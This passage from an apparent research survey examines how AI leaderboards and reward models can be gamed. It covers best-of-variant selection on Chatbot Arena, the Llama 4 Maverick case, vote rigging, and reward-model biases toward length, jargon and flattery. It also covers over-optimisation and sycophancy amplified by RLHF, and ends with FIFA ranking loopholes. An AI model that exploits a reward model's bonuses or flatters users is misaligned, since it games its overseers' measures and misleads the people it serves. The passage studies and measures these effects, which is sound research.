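It is possible to separate the two effects. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of σ, the best measured score will exceed the average variant's true score by e_N × √(σ² + s²). A share σ²/(σ² + s²) of that gain is real and the rest is luck. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the results are:

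| Spread of true scores (σ) | Total gain | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 47.2 | 42.9 | 4.3 |

When the variants differ more, the developer gains more, but less of that gain comes from luck. With a spread of 20 points, the published score is 47 points above the average variant but only about 4 above the chosen variant's true score.

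Whether the 43 points of real improvement count as distortion depends on what the ranking is for. For someone choosing between released models, only the 4 points of luck are inflation, because the other 43 reflect how good the models are. Someone comparing developers may count all 47 as distortion. Singh and colleagues simulate a case in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer can test several variants. Improvement here means only that Arena's voters prefer the model.

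Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site by entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is only 1.1 times its standard error. The gap also exaggerates the benefit of entering twice, because the lower score was probably unlucky. At this level of precision, the better of two identical entries should on average score about 6 points too high.

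Next, they entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real. This suggests that final candidates can differ by much more than the noise, but two versions of one model are too few to estimate a typical spread.

#### Later estimates

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates the gain from luck by resampling 4,676 Arena battles. The best of 27 variants gains 56, 45 or 32 points, depending on how the analyst sets up the scoring. Because the sample is small, these figures would greatly overstate the gain on the live leaderboard, where the median model has 3,464 votes of its own at launch. For that many votes, the formula above gives about 12 points.

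Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many variants a developer could have tried without disclosing them before a published lead might be luck. The number depends on how alike the variants are, because similar models tend to get the same questions right. Trying 27 similar models can be equivalent to trying 5 to 19 independent ones. Similarity probably lowers the effective number less on Arena, where each variant faces different prompts and voters.

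Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed tests. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The top model's lead passed the ordinary statistical test, and would still have been convincing with 13 to 17 hidden variants under two of their assumptions about similarity, but not with 27. Noise alone made the order of most neighbours doubtful, so correcting for hidden entries would have changed little.

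#### Learning from the voters

Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts their models received from Arena in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. They trained three versions of a model on different amounts of Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B, and the version whose training mix was 70% Arena data won 49.9%. These two versions scored almost the same on the MMLU knowledge test, at 66.5% and 65.9%.

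LMArena objects that an AI model, not human voters, judged these comparisons. The experiment shows that such training can improve results on Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge, but it doesn't measure how many Arena points a developer would gain.

### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which assumes that they release the model they tested. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard, labelled "Experimental", was different from the one the public could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the public version. According to press reports at the time, the experimental version ranked second and the public one 32nd.

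Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large. Even if Meta had chosen the experimental version as the best of 27 equal variants, luck would have added only about 13 points. In the experiments with the Aya models, neighbouring entries were about 4 points apart, so 13 points would move a model three or four places. At the same spacing, moving 30 places would take more than 100 points.

The votes for the experimental version may all have been honest, and its high rank may have been accurate. The ranking misled people because they would have used the public model instead. More votes for the experimental version would only have made its score more precise. An operator can measure this kind of inflation directly by testing the public model, as LMArena did.

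Arena's rules have changed since then. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, a May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) marked the score as provisional until the public model had 2,000 new votes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies a "preliminary" label to any model that first collected votes anonymously, regardless of how many variants the developer tested. It doesn't specify how many new votes remove the label.

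Arena now also lists some models up to two weeks before their public release. Their developers must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the public version differs. This rule targets the Maverick problem, at least for models listed early.

Developers can still test several variants and keep the unused results private. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every result and capping the number of variants, for example at three. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a score, though it says most models have more. If 27 equally good variants each had 1,000 votes, the highest initial score would be about 22 points too high by chance.

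### Separating style from substance

Voters may prefer a longer or better-formatted answer even when its content is no better. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control, which adds style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ·z))

Here z measures the difference in style between the two answers, and γ measures how strongly that difference affects votes. Li and colleagues used four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. For length,

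z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so a 20-token difference matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Suppose a model usually writes 600 tokens when its opponents write 400, so its z is 0.2. If γ were 0.5, length would add 0.1 to the exponent, or about 17 points. Style control would attribute those points to length and lower the model's score accordingly.

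The correction changed the real ranking noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

Style control may also remove real quality. The regression estimates γ from whether a model wins more often in battles where its answer is longer than usual for that pairing. But an answer may be longer because there is more to say. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that shows its reasoning, which is longer and may also be better. If voters reward the reasoning, the regression will attribute some of its effect to length and underrate models that explain their work.

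The correction can also miss things that voters like. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended it with emoji counts and a measure of how positive an answer sounds, but warned that positive answers may also tend to be better.

The ordinary ranking in effect treats all the points a model gains from style as deserved, while the controlled ranking removes those gained from the measured features. This resembles counting flagged runs as successes or as failures, except that the two scores aren't strict bounds, because other features of style may still affect both. If two models keep the same order in both rankings, length and formatting probably don't explain the difference between them. If they swap, the votes alone can't show which order is right. A randomised experiment could test this by showing voters longer and shorter versions of the same content. Li and colleagues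 said in 2024 that they hoped to run such experiments.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so correcting for position is much less likely to penalise a good model than correcting for length.

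### Rigged votes and fragile rankings

Bad votes can distort scores without changing the order. Suppose one voter in ten chooses at random. A model that should win 64% of its battles against a rival will win only 62.6%, and its 100-point lead will shrink to about 90. Random votes pull the models' scores closer together, much like a loophole that everyone uses.

Votes for a chosen model are more harmful because they inflate one score. If a model has 3,000 votes and wins half its battles against equal opponents, 100 extra wins would raise its score by about 11 points, the same as LMArena's estimate of the gain from choosing the best of 50 variants. The same 100 wins would add only about one point for a model with 30,000 votes, so new models, which have fewer votes, are easier to promote.

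Hiding the models' names offers only partial protection, because voters may recognise a model from its answers. Singh and colleagues cite several studies of this weakness but did not investigate it themselves. In one of these studies, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. Even votes in battles between other models could help, because Arena calculates all the scores together. The study measures how exploitable the ranking is, not whether anyone has rigged it, and a simulation on past votes can't fully reproduce the live site's defences, which include bot detection and daily voting limits.

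#### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues tested how much the ranking depends on a few votes by searching for those whose removal would change the order most. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two changed the top model.

When removing two votes changes which model ranks first, it mostly means that the top two were almost tied. For a model with n votes against equal opponents, removing r of its losses raises its score by about 347r/n points. With 3,000 votes, removing two losses adds less than a quarter of a point. If both losses were to its closest rival, the rival's score falls by the same amount, so the gap changes by about half a point. The standard error of each score is 6.3 points, so a lead that small is not good evidence that one model is better.

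The formula also implies that removing √n carefully chosen votes changes a score by about one standard error. For a model with 3,000 votes, that is 55 votes, or just under 2%. Overturning a lead of two standard errors (of the difference between the two scores) would take about 155 of one model's votes, or roughly half as many if they all came from battles between the two models. A ranking that changes when two votes are removed is fragile, but that doesn't mean anyone rigged it. Close races are also the easiest to rig, because a few false votes can decide them.

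#### Looking for actual manipulation

Neither study estimates how many votes on Arena are rigged. Singh and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily do so, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it releases its data.

Arena has added several filters of its own. In July 2025, it strengthened its limit on repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of votes, and its filter for conversations in which users try to identify a model, which affects less than 4%. In September 2025, it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. The changelog doesn't list how many votes this last filter removed or which models moved in the ranking.

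In January 2026, Arena applied its filters more consistently across all votes and reported only minimal changes in rank. This suggests that the newly removed votes had little effect on the ranking. The change doesn't measure the total effect of rigging, because earlier filters had already removed some suspicious votes and some rigged votes may still look normal.

Arena could publish a better estimate by calculating the ranking with and without the votes of suspicious users. It could also remove the same number of ordinary votes at random, the same kind of control that Dong and colleagues used for SWE-bench Verified. If removing the suspicious votes lowered one model far more than the random removals did, that would be evidence of targeted voting, but it wouldn't show who was responsible. A developer's fans could produce the same pattern without the developer's knowledge.

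## Reward models: how much of the score comes from the exploit

Developers usually train a reward model on the same kind of data Arena collects. People or AI judges mark the better of two answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to give that answer a higher score. Training usually uses the same Bradley-Terry model as Arena's ratings, with an answer's reward in place of a model's strength.

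A reward model has a loophole if it gives extra points for a feature, such as length, formatting or flattery, that doesn't make the answer better.

Whether the extra points matter depends on how a developer uses the scores. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, so a bonus matters only if it changes the winner. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce high-scoring answers more often, and its results also depend on the size of the differences between scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way can still produce different trained models.

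### Why correlation misleads

The quickest check is to compare the average reward of answers with and without the feature, or to correlate the reward with the feature. But if the feature is length, for example, a longer answer may score higher because it explains more, and using either method would count the whole difference as an effect of length.

Pooling answers to different prompts adds another error. Suppose an easy question gets answers of 50 and 60 words, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and a harder question gets answers of 500 and 600 words, with rewards of 3.0 and 2.9. Length and reward correlate strongly across the four answers, but the shorter answer has the higher reward on both prompts. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, so only the correlation within each prompt affects its choice.

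A correlation can even have the wrong sign. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared a wrong answer with a correct one, which was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An unbiased model would favour the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model, built on the language model DeBERTa, favoured it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models favoured it less often when it was padded, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the old preference for length.

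Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, was biased against padding, yet its reward still had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. Correcting the bias raised the correlation to 0.31. An auditor who relied on the correlation would have tried to lower it, which would have made the bias worse.

### Rewriting answers to isolate one feature

A cleaner approach is to change the feature and leave the rest of the answer alone. An AI model can rewrite an answer to make it longer, for example, and the reward model can score both versions. But the rewriter also fixes typos and tidies the formatting, which may raise the reward by more than the extra length does.

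Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting twice. The second rewrite changes the feature back, and the comparison is between the two rewrites, since both have had the tidying. With R for the reward, the estimate for an answer that starts without the feature is

effect = R(feature added) − R(feature added, then removed)

and for an answer that starts with it

effect = R(feature removed, then added back) − R(feature removed)

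The average over all answers is the RATE estimate.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter itself should not affect the reward. One misspelt review scored −7.6. The rewriter changed its opening to a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When the rewriter restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect, whereas using the original review in place of the second rewrite would suggest that a vowel lowers the score by two points.

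Reber and colleagues also publish the rewards for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of long answers to everyday questions. They are enough for a small worked example of the effect of length:

| Starting answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | One-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, on industrialisation | 0.1064 | 0.1283 (longer) | 0.1208 (shorter) | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
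| Long, on hurricanes | 0.1352 | 0.1343 (shorter) | 0.1397 (longer) | 0.0009 | 0.0054 |
| Average of all eight | | | | 0.0188 | 0.0020 |

The four long originals score 0.0141 more on average than the four short ones. This simple comparison and the single rewrite both suggest a clear effect of length. RATE estimates the effect at 0.0020, with a standard error of 0.0026, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the difference comes from the effect shown in the first row, where the original and the second rewrite are both short versions of the same answer, but the second rewrite scores 0.0144 more.

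On full datasets with several leading reward models, the simple comparison also gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of these models may be mostly an artefact of careless measurement. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice for RATE cost only about $60.

RATE assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and that they add to the reward separately from the feature. The second rewrite must also undo the whole change. If a lengthened answer is still longer than the original after the second rewrite, RATE will underestimate the effect of length. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature carries over to a model trained with that reward model.

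#### Comparing with human choices

A reward model's bonus for a feature is a fault only if people value the feature less than the model does. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite to make pairs of answers that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the study compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

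The reward models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people favoured it in 33.7%. For jargon, the reward models' rate was 47.5% and people's was 20.9%. Both the reward models and people chose the structured answer about 90% of the time, so that preference was hardly a loophole. On average, the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices.

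Across the five features and all the models tested, including three general-purpose AI judges, the model's choice differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of that reflects disagreement among the human raters, who individually differed from their own panel's majority in 14% to 28% of cases, depending on the feature.

The feature is also deliberately exaggerated in these pairs, so the results are better evidence of exploitability than of behavior in ordinary use, where two candidate answers may barely differ in jargon or flattery.

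### Adjusting for length by regression

An auditor who can't rewrite the answers can use existing comparisons to estimate a feature's effect on the score and subtract it. The best-known early example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often an AI judge prefers their answers to a baseline model's on 805 instructions. The judge isn't a trained reward model, but it serves the same purpose and had the same bias toward long answers.

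Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression in which three terms determine the chance that a model's answer wins:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(model + φ × length + instruction))

The first term is the difference between the two models, and the third accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The length term uses the difference in length between the answers, compressed so that very large differences add little extra. Setting this term to zero gives a prediction of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes.

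Before the correction, one GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also changed the ranking. An older GPT-4 model, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places, and a Mistral-based entry with answers 28% longer than the baseline's fell eight. In the lower part of the table, where win rates were close together, one model dropped 12 places although its win rate changed by only half a point.

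The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena's, up from 0.94 for the old one. The comparison covers only 38 models, and the improvement falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also like long answers, so agreement with them is imperfect evidence that the correction removed the right amount.

The correction created a new loophole. When Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers down to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restraining the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. The correction also left part of the old loophole open. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing only the target length given to a model moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

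### Picking the winners again

Best-of-n uses only the top answer, so the most direct test is to repeat the selection without the feature's effect. The auditor generates n answers to each prompt, records which one the original reward model ranks first, then corrects the rewards and records the new winner. People, an answer key or an independent judge then grade both winners.

This gives the share of prompts on which the winner changed and the change in true quality, which can differ a lot. Suppose the correction changes the winner on 100 of 500 prompts, and the new winner is better on 40, worse on 25 and equally good on 35. A fifth of the winners changed, but the net gain is only 15 prompts, or 3 percentage points. That gain could be due to chance (McNemar's test, z = 1.9).

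Any change to the rewards will replace some winners, especially when the top answers have similar rewards. A useful control is to add random noise of the same size as the correction and count how many winners the noise changes.

Fein and colleagues used re-selection to test a correction that works inside the reward model. They averaged the model's internal representations of long correct answers, subtracted the average for short ones, and treated the result as the direction that encodes length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the representation of a new answer, the corrected version is

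h − (p · h) p

which removes everything in h that lies along p. The reward model then scores what remains.

Lamparth and colleagues, whose paper has the same lead authors as the first, had a small language model write 64 answers to each of 807 school mathematics problems. Five reward models then picked the best answer to each problem with and without the correction, and the paper gives the results for each reward model. The team also tested a simpler correction from other researchers, which fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward.

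| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length, within prompts | Correct winners, original (%) | Length direction removed (%) | Pooled curve subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | 32.8 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | 68.3 | 68.5 | 68.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | 65.8 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
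| Average | | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.2 |

Removing the length direction raised average accuracy by 0.7 points. All of the gain came from DeBERTa, the only model with a sizeable correlation. Accuracy changed by 0.2 points or less for the four newer models. Length had almost no effect on the mathematical quality of the answers these models ranked highest, even though they showed significant length biases on the specially written answers.

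On AlpacaEval's more open-ended prompts, the corrected winners beat the original ones in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models, but in 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B. These length-controlled win rates still depend somewhat on length, so the small differences from 50% are uncertain.

A correction can target the wrong correlation, as the pooled curve did. On AlpacaEval, it cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average correlation within prompts, ignoring its sign, rose slightly from 0.103 to 0.116. Skywork-Qwen-8B went from mildly favouring long answers (0.065) to penalising them more strongly (−0.138). On the mathematics problems, the same correction lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's score by 3.6 points, or about 29 correct answers.

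### Why a small effect can grow

An exploit that hardly matters among ordinary answers can dominate once a developer selects or trains hard for reward. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an oddity that earns them enough extra reward to beat any answer without it. Best-of-64 would select an answer with the oddity on 47% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 on nearly all of them.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a bonus in a similar way. Developers often add a penalty, of strength k, that discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. If training worked perfectly, each answer's probability would change according to

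new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / k)

If 1% of answers have a feature and are otherwise no better or worse than the rest, a bonus of k raises their share to 2.7%, and a bonus of 5k raises it to 60%. The same bonus therefore raises the share much more when the penalty is weak.

Milder bonuses do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse the case in which quality and the bonus vary independently and both follow normal curves. The part of an answer's above-average reward that reflects quality is then, on average,

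variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of bonus)

If the bonus has half the standard deviation of quality, quality's share is 1/1.25, or 80%, and the other 20% is inflation. Choosing from more candidates increases the inflation in points, but it also raises the winner's quality.

#### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues found that optimising against a reward model eventually lowered the quality of the answers. They measured quality with a large "gold" reward model because human judgements would have been too expensive. They used the gold model's choices on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

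They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of a model's answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of KL, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model, and larger reward models did better. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1).

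With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would give these results:

| Candidates (n) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Without the β term, the gold score would equal d, so the term lowers the score by 0.16 points with four candidates and by 0.79 with 64, about five times as much. An auditor who tested with four candidates would badly underestimate the loss for a developer who uses 64.

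Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still predicted the gold score well when they tested it with as many as 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

However, the coefficients don't carry over to a new system, so an auditor has to measure the curve for the reward model in question. The coefficients describe a gold model's scores instead of people's judgments, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve changes with the amount of preference data.

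#### Measuring at the strength actually used

For best-of-n, this means running the re-selection test with the same n and the same answer-writing model that the developer uses. Testing a few smaller values of n as well shows whether the loss grows as n increases.

For reinforcement learning, the auditor can save copies of the model at several points during training, generate new answers from each, and have people or an independent judge grade them. Plotting the grades against KL shows where quality peaks and whether the developer stops training before or after the peak. To estimate the effect of one feature, the auditor trains a second model without the bonus for that feature and compares the two, using several random seeds for each.

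KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL for one is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the reward model's score.

For flattery, the prompts need a further split by which response earns more reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) takes prompts in which the user has made a mistake and compares the average reward for agreeing with the average reward for correcting the user. It then separates the prompts where agreeing earns more from those where correcting does, and tracks each group as n increases. If the effects in the two groups run in opposite directions, an average over all prompts could hide both.

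Tests on fixed sets of answers can't replace these measurements, because they only moderately predict what happens when a model is optimised against a reward model. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers optimised against ten reward models and compared the outcomes with the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of fixed answer pairs. The Spearman correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

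### Do corrections improve the trained model?

Recent reward models still have many biases. Fein and colleagues tested several on questions the models normally marked correctly, but added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began by expressing doubt.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on examples in which the answer with more jargon, padding or another unwanted feature was the worse one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Only the falls for vagueness (22.7 points) and jargon (17.0 points) were statistically clear. For length, disagreement fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0. Disagreement over structure and flattery rose slightly. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed,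 but the researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards.

Sycophancy is hard to remove because agreeing with the user is often right. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction associated with agreement, they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) instead describes a reward model that adds up weighted scores for named behaviours. This model learned a positive weight for sycophancy from an AI model's preference labels, although the written principles behind those labels discourage sycophancy. Forbidding positive weights for undesirable behaviours made the reward less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

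There is much less evidence about the final trained model. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only when Lamparth and colleagues retested them. Another 12 reported that the quality of a model's answers improved after training or selection, but didn't check whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of those answers.

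Other biases can grow because features are linked. A shorter answer has less room for doubt, for example, and reward models tend to favour confident answers anyway. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracting a penalty for length:

reward used = original reward − λ × tokens / 100

They trained four copies at each of three penalty strengths.

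| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points while the model became more confident, a problem the multiple-choice test did not detect. The 95% interval for the 41% figure is wide (29% to 52%), but the fall is statistically significant.

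Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer and left accuracy unchanged. On these measures, the penalty did a great deal of harm to fix a loophole that had done almost none. The experiment may understate the loophole's effect, though, because it capped answers at 256 tokens during training, which left little room for padding. It also used only one small model and one reward model, and the researchers set the penalty's strength by hand rather than from an estimate of the bias.

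A length correction also worked poorly in the direct-training experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. It changed the balance between KL and quality but didn't relieve over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy along with true quality. If quality falls, they suggest trying the correction at several lower strengths. If quality improves at one of these, the full correction was too strong. If none helps, the correction is probably removing something that made the answers better.

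## What sports and citation rankings show

Sports federations and citation databases also publish rankings with known loopholes, and researchers have estimated the effects of several of them. When few entrants have used a loophole, researchers have few cases to count, so they can simulate the competition to estimate how often the loophole would benefit an entrant. When a ranking already includes credit for doubtful results, they can remove that credit and recalculate the ranking.

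### Simulation, for loopholes few have used

#### Friendlies in the FIFA ranking

From 2006 to 2018, a national football team could lower its score in the world ranking by winning a match. FIFA, football's governing body, awarded points for each match:

points = result × importance × opponent's strength × confederation strength

A win counted as 3, a draw as 1 and a defeat as 0. Importance was 1 for a friendly, 2.5 for a World Cup qualifier and 4 for a World Cup match. The opponent's strength was roughly 200 minus its rank, and the continent factor was close to 1 for the strongest continents. FIFA averaged each team's points for each of the past four years, then added the four averages, giving less weight to older ones.

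Averaging created the loophole. Suppose a team has played eight qualifiers in a year and averages 900 points. It then wins a friendly against the team ranked 50th, which earns 3 × 1 × 150 = 450 points and lowers its average to 850. If it draws a second friendly against a similarly ranked team, the average falls to 780. The team would have stayed at 900 if it had played neither match.

A high rank was valuable in the draw for the 2018 World Cup. The host, Russia, joined the seven highest-ranked qualified teams of October 2017 in the top pot, which kept them apart in the group stage. Poland, which had played only one friendly in the previous twelve months, ranked sixth and got a top seed, while Spain ranked eighth and missed out. Poland then finished last in its group, but three matches are too few to show that its rank was inflated. A proper estimate would add the missing friendlies for Poland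 and for any rivals that had avoided them.

Lasek, Szlávik and colleagues (2016), in *How to improve a team's position in the FIFA ranking?*, treated the loophole as a scheduling problem and used simulation to show how a team could improve its position. According to *An analytics approach to the FIFA ranking*, their strategies choose opponents for friendlies to maximise the team's chance of moving up. This kind of simulation needs a separate measure of ability to predict the results of possible matches. It then applies the official formula to those results and compares the ranks that different schedules produce. This shows what a team could gain by choosing its opponents strategically, but not how many teams do so.

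In 2018, FIFA replaced the averages with a running total based on the Elo system from chess:

new points = old points + importance × (result − expected result)

A win now counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a defeat as 0. The expected result lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the gap in points between the teams. A win always beats the expected result, so it can no longer lower a team's score. A team with more points than it deserves still benefits from not playing, because it keeps points that it would lose on average by playing.

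The new formula also started from the old ranking. FIFA gave the first team 1,600 points and each team below it four fewer than the one above. It describes this smooth transition as one of the new method's main advantages. A team that was ten places too high therefore began with about 40 undeserved points. Under the new formula, a qualifier against an evenly matched opponent removes about 2.4% of that excess on average, so halving it would take around 29 qualifiers, or several years' worth.

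The fix left other weaknesses in the ranking. *FIFA ranking* (2021) analyses matches played since the change and concludes that weighting them by importance makes the ranking worse at predicting results.

#### When losing helps a team qualify

Studies of tournament rules usually examine whether a team could ever gain by losing. In *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility*, Csató (2021) asked how often this would happen in the European qualifiers for the 2022 World Cup.

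The 55 teams played in ten groups. Each group winner qualified directly, and each runner-up went to the play-offs. Two more play-off places went to the highest-ranked teams that had won their groups in an earlier competition, the Nations League, but finished outside the top two of their qualifying groups.

A low-ranked Nations League winner therefore benefited when higher-ranked winners finished in the top two of their qualifying groups and didn't need the extra places. For example, Albania and Hungary were in the same qualifying group, and Hungary ranked higher. If Albania had little chance of finishing in the top two, it could deliberately lose both its matches against Hungary to help Hungary into the top two, and might then get an extra place itself.

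Csató's simulation had three steps:

1. Draw the groups under the official rules.
2. Simulate every match. Elo ratings, with 100 points added for the home team, determine how many goals each side can expect, and a random draw around that number gives the score.
3. Find the Nations League winner that came closest to an extra place without getting one. Give a higher-ranked rival in its group 100 additional goals in both their matches, and check whether the team that lost would now reach the play-offs.

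Csató ran this simulation 10 million times and found that losing would have helped a team in about 1.4% of the tournaments. With so many runs, the sampling error is about 0.004 percentage points. The ratings and the goal model are larger sources of uncertainty, although Csató thinks a more sophisticated model would be unlikely to change the main findings.

The problem is much larger than average for a few teams. In 0.8% of all tournaments, Slovenia would have gained by losing to Hungary, so this pairing accounts for more than half the total. The two teams had about a 10% chance of landing in the same group, and when they did, Slovenia had about an 8% chance of gaining by losing.

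To reduce the risk, Csató proposed keeping 14 pairs of teams apart in the draw. With this change, losing would help a team in less than 0.013% of tournaments, more than a hundredfold reduction. The organisers already kept some countries apart for political reasons, so the change required no new kind of rule. It also had little effect on who qualified. Slovenia and Montenegro became somewhat more likely to reach the World Cup, while every other team's chance changed by less than half a percentage point.

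The simulation counts a tournament only if losing would have worked given all the other results, but a real team would have to decide before it knew them. The 1.4% therefore measures how often an opportunity arises, not how often a team would recognise or take it. Csató argues that even rare opportunities can damage a competition, because no team can prove that it played honestly.

#### Deliberate losing in the NBA

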